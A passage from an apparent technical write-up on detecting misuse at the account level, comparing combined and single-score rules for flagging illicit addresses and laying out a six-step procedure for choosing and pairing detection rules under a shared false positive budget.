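Requiring both rules to agree risks missing illicit addresses, as Malik's results show. He filled 90% of a review list with the addresses that had the highest geometric mean of the transaction-based score and the whole-address score. The geometric mean is high only when both scores are reasonably high. He filled the rest with addresses on which the two scores disagreed sharply. On average over the ten test periods, this list contained 13.3% of the illicit addresses, while the better of the two single-score lists in each period contained 18.3%.

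That comparison puts the combination at a disadvantage, because nobody knows in advance which list will do better in a given period. But Malik's figures for each period show that using the whole-address list every time would have found 17.4%, and using the transaction list every time would have found 12.8%, only slightly less than the combination. The better list changed between periods, and the geometric mean lowered the rank of addresses that only one classifier recognised. When Malik pooled all the periods, the combination did best, with 39.4 illicit addresses per 100 reviews against 30.2 and 3.4, so averaging scores can work when both are informative about the same cases.

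### A procedure for an unknown pattern

A provider can choose between rules with fairly little data, as long as it tests them on whole accounts.

1. Collect past cases of misuse, and record how many messages each account sent, how many were harmful and how they scored. Include cases from user reports and random audits, not just those that existing rules caught.
2. Remove near-identical messages, then divide innocent accounts into groups by volume. Within each group, set every candidate rule's threshold to the same account-level false positive rate. To set a rate of 1% with reasonable precision, a group needs at least several thousand accounts, because 1,000 accounts would contain only about ten false alarms.
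3. Insert the harmful messages from each case into innocent accounts with 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 messages, and measure recall for each rule. This preserves the real shape of the benign scores and their correlations, which the normal model leaves out. The result is a table like the first one in this section, but for the provider's own classifier.
4. If one rule is best or close to best for every kind of misuse that matters, use it alone. A second rule would take part of the false positive budget and add little.
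5. Otherwise, pair the maximum with the rule that best catches what the maximum misses. This is usually a count when the misuse involves a handful of moderate scores, and a centred sum or mean when much of the account is involved. Running sums with decay also need a test with different spacings between the harmful messages.
6. Divide the false positive budget according to how much harm each kind of misuse could cause, and not just how common it is. Then check the pair on innocent accounts that played no part in setting the thresholds. If the two rules often flag the same innocent accounts, their combined rate will be below the budget, and the provider can lower both thresholds slightly.

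The provider should also record which rule flagged each account. If reviewers keep confirming cases from one rule and rejecting those from the other, the provider can move some of the second rule's budget to the first. It should still keep a small share for the second, because a rule that has found nothing so far may be the only one that can detect a new kind of misuse.
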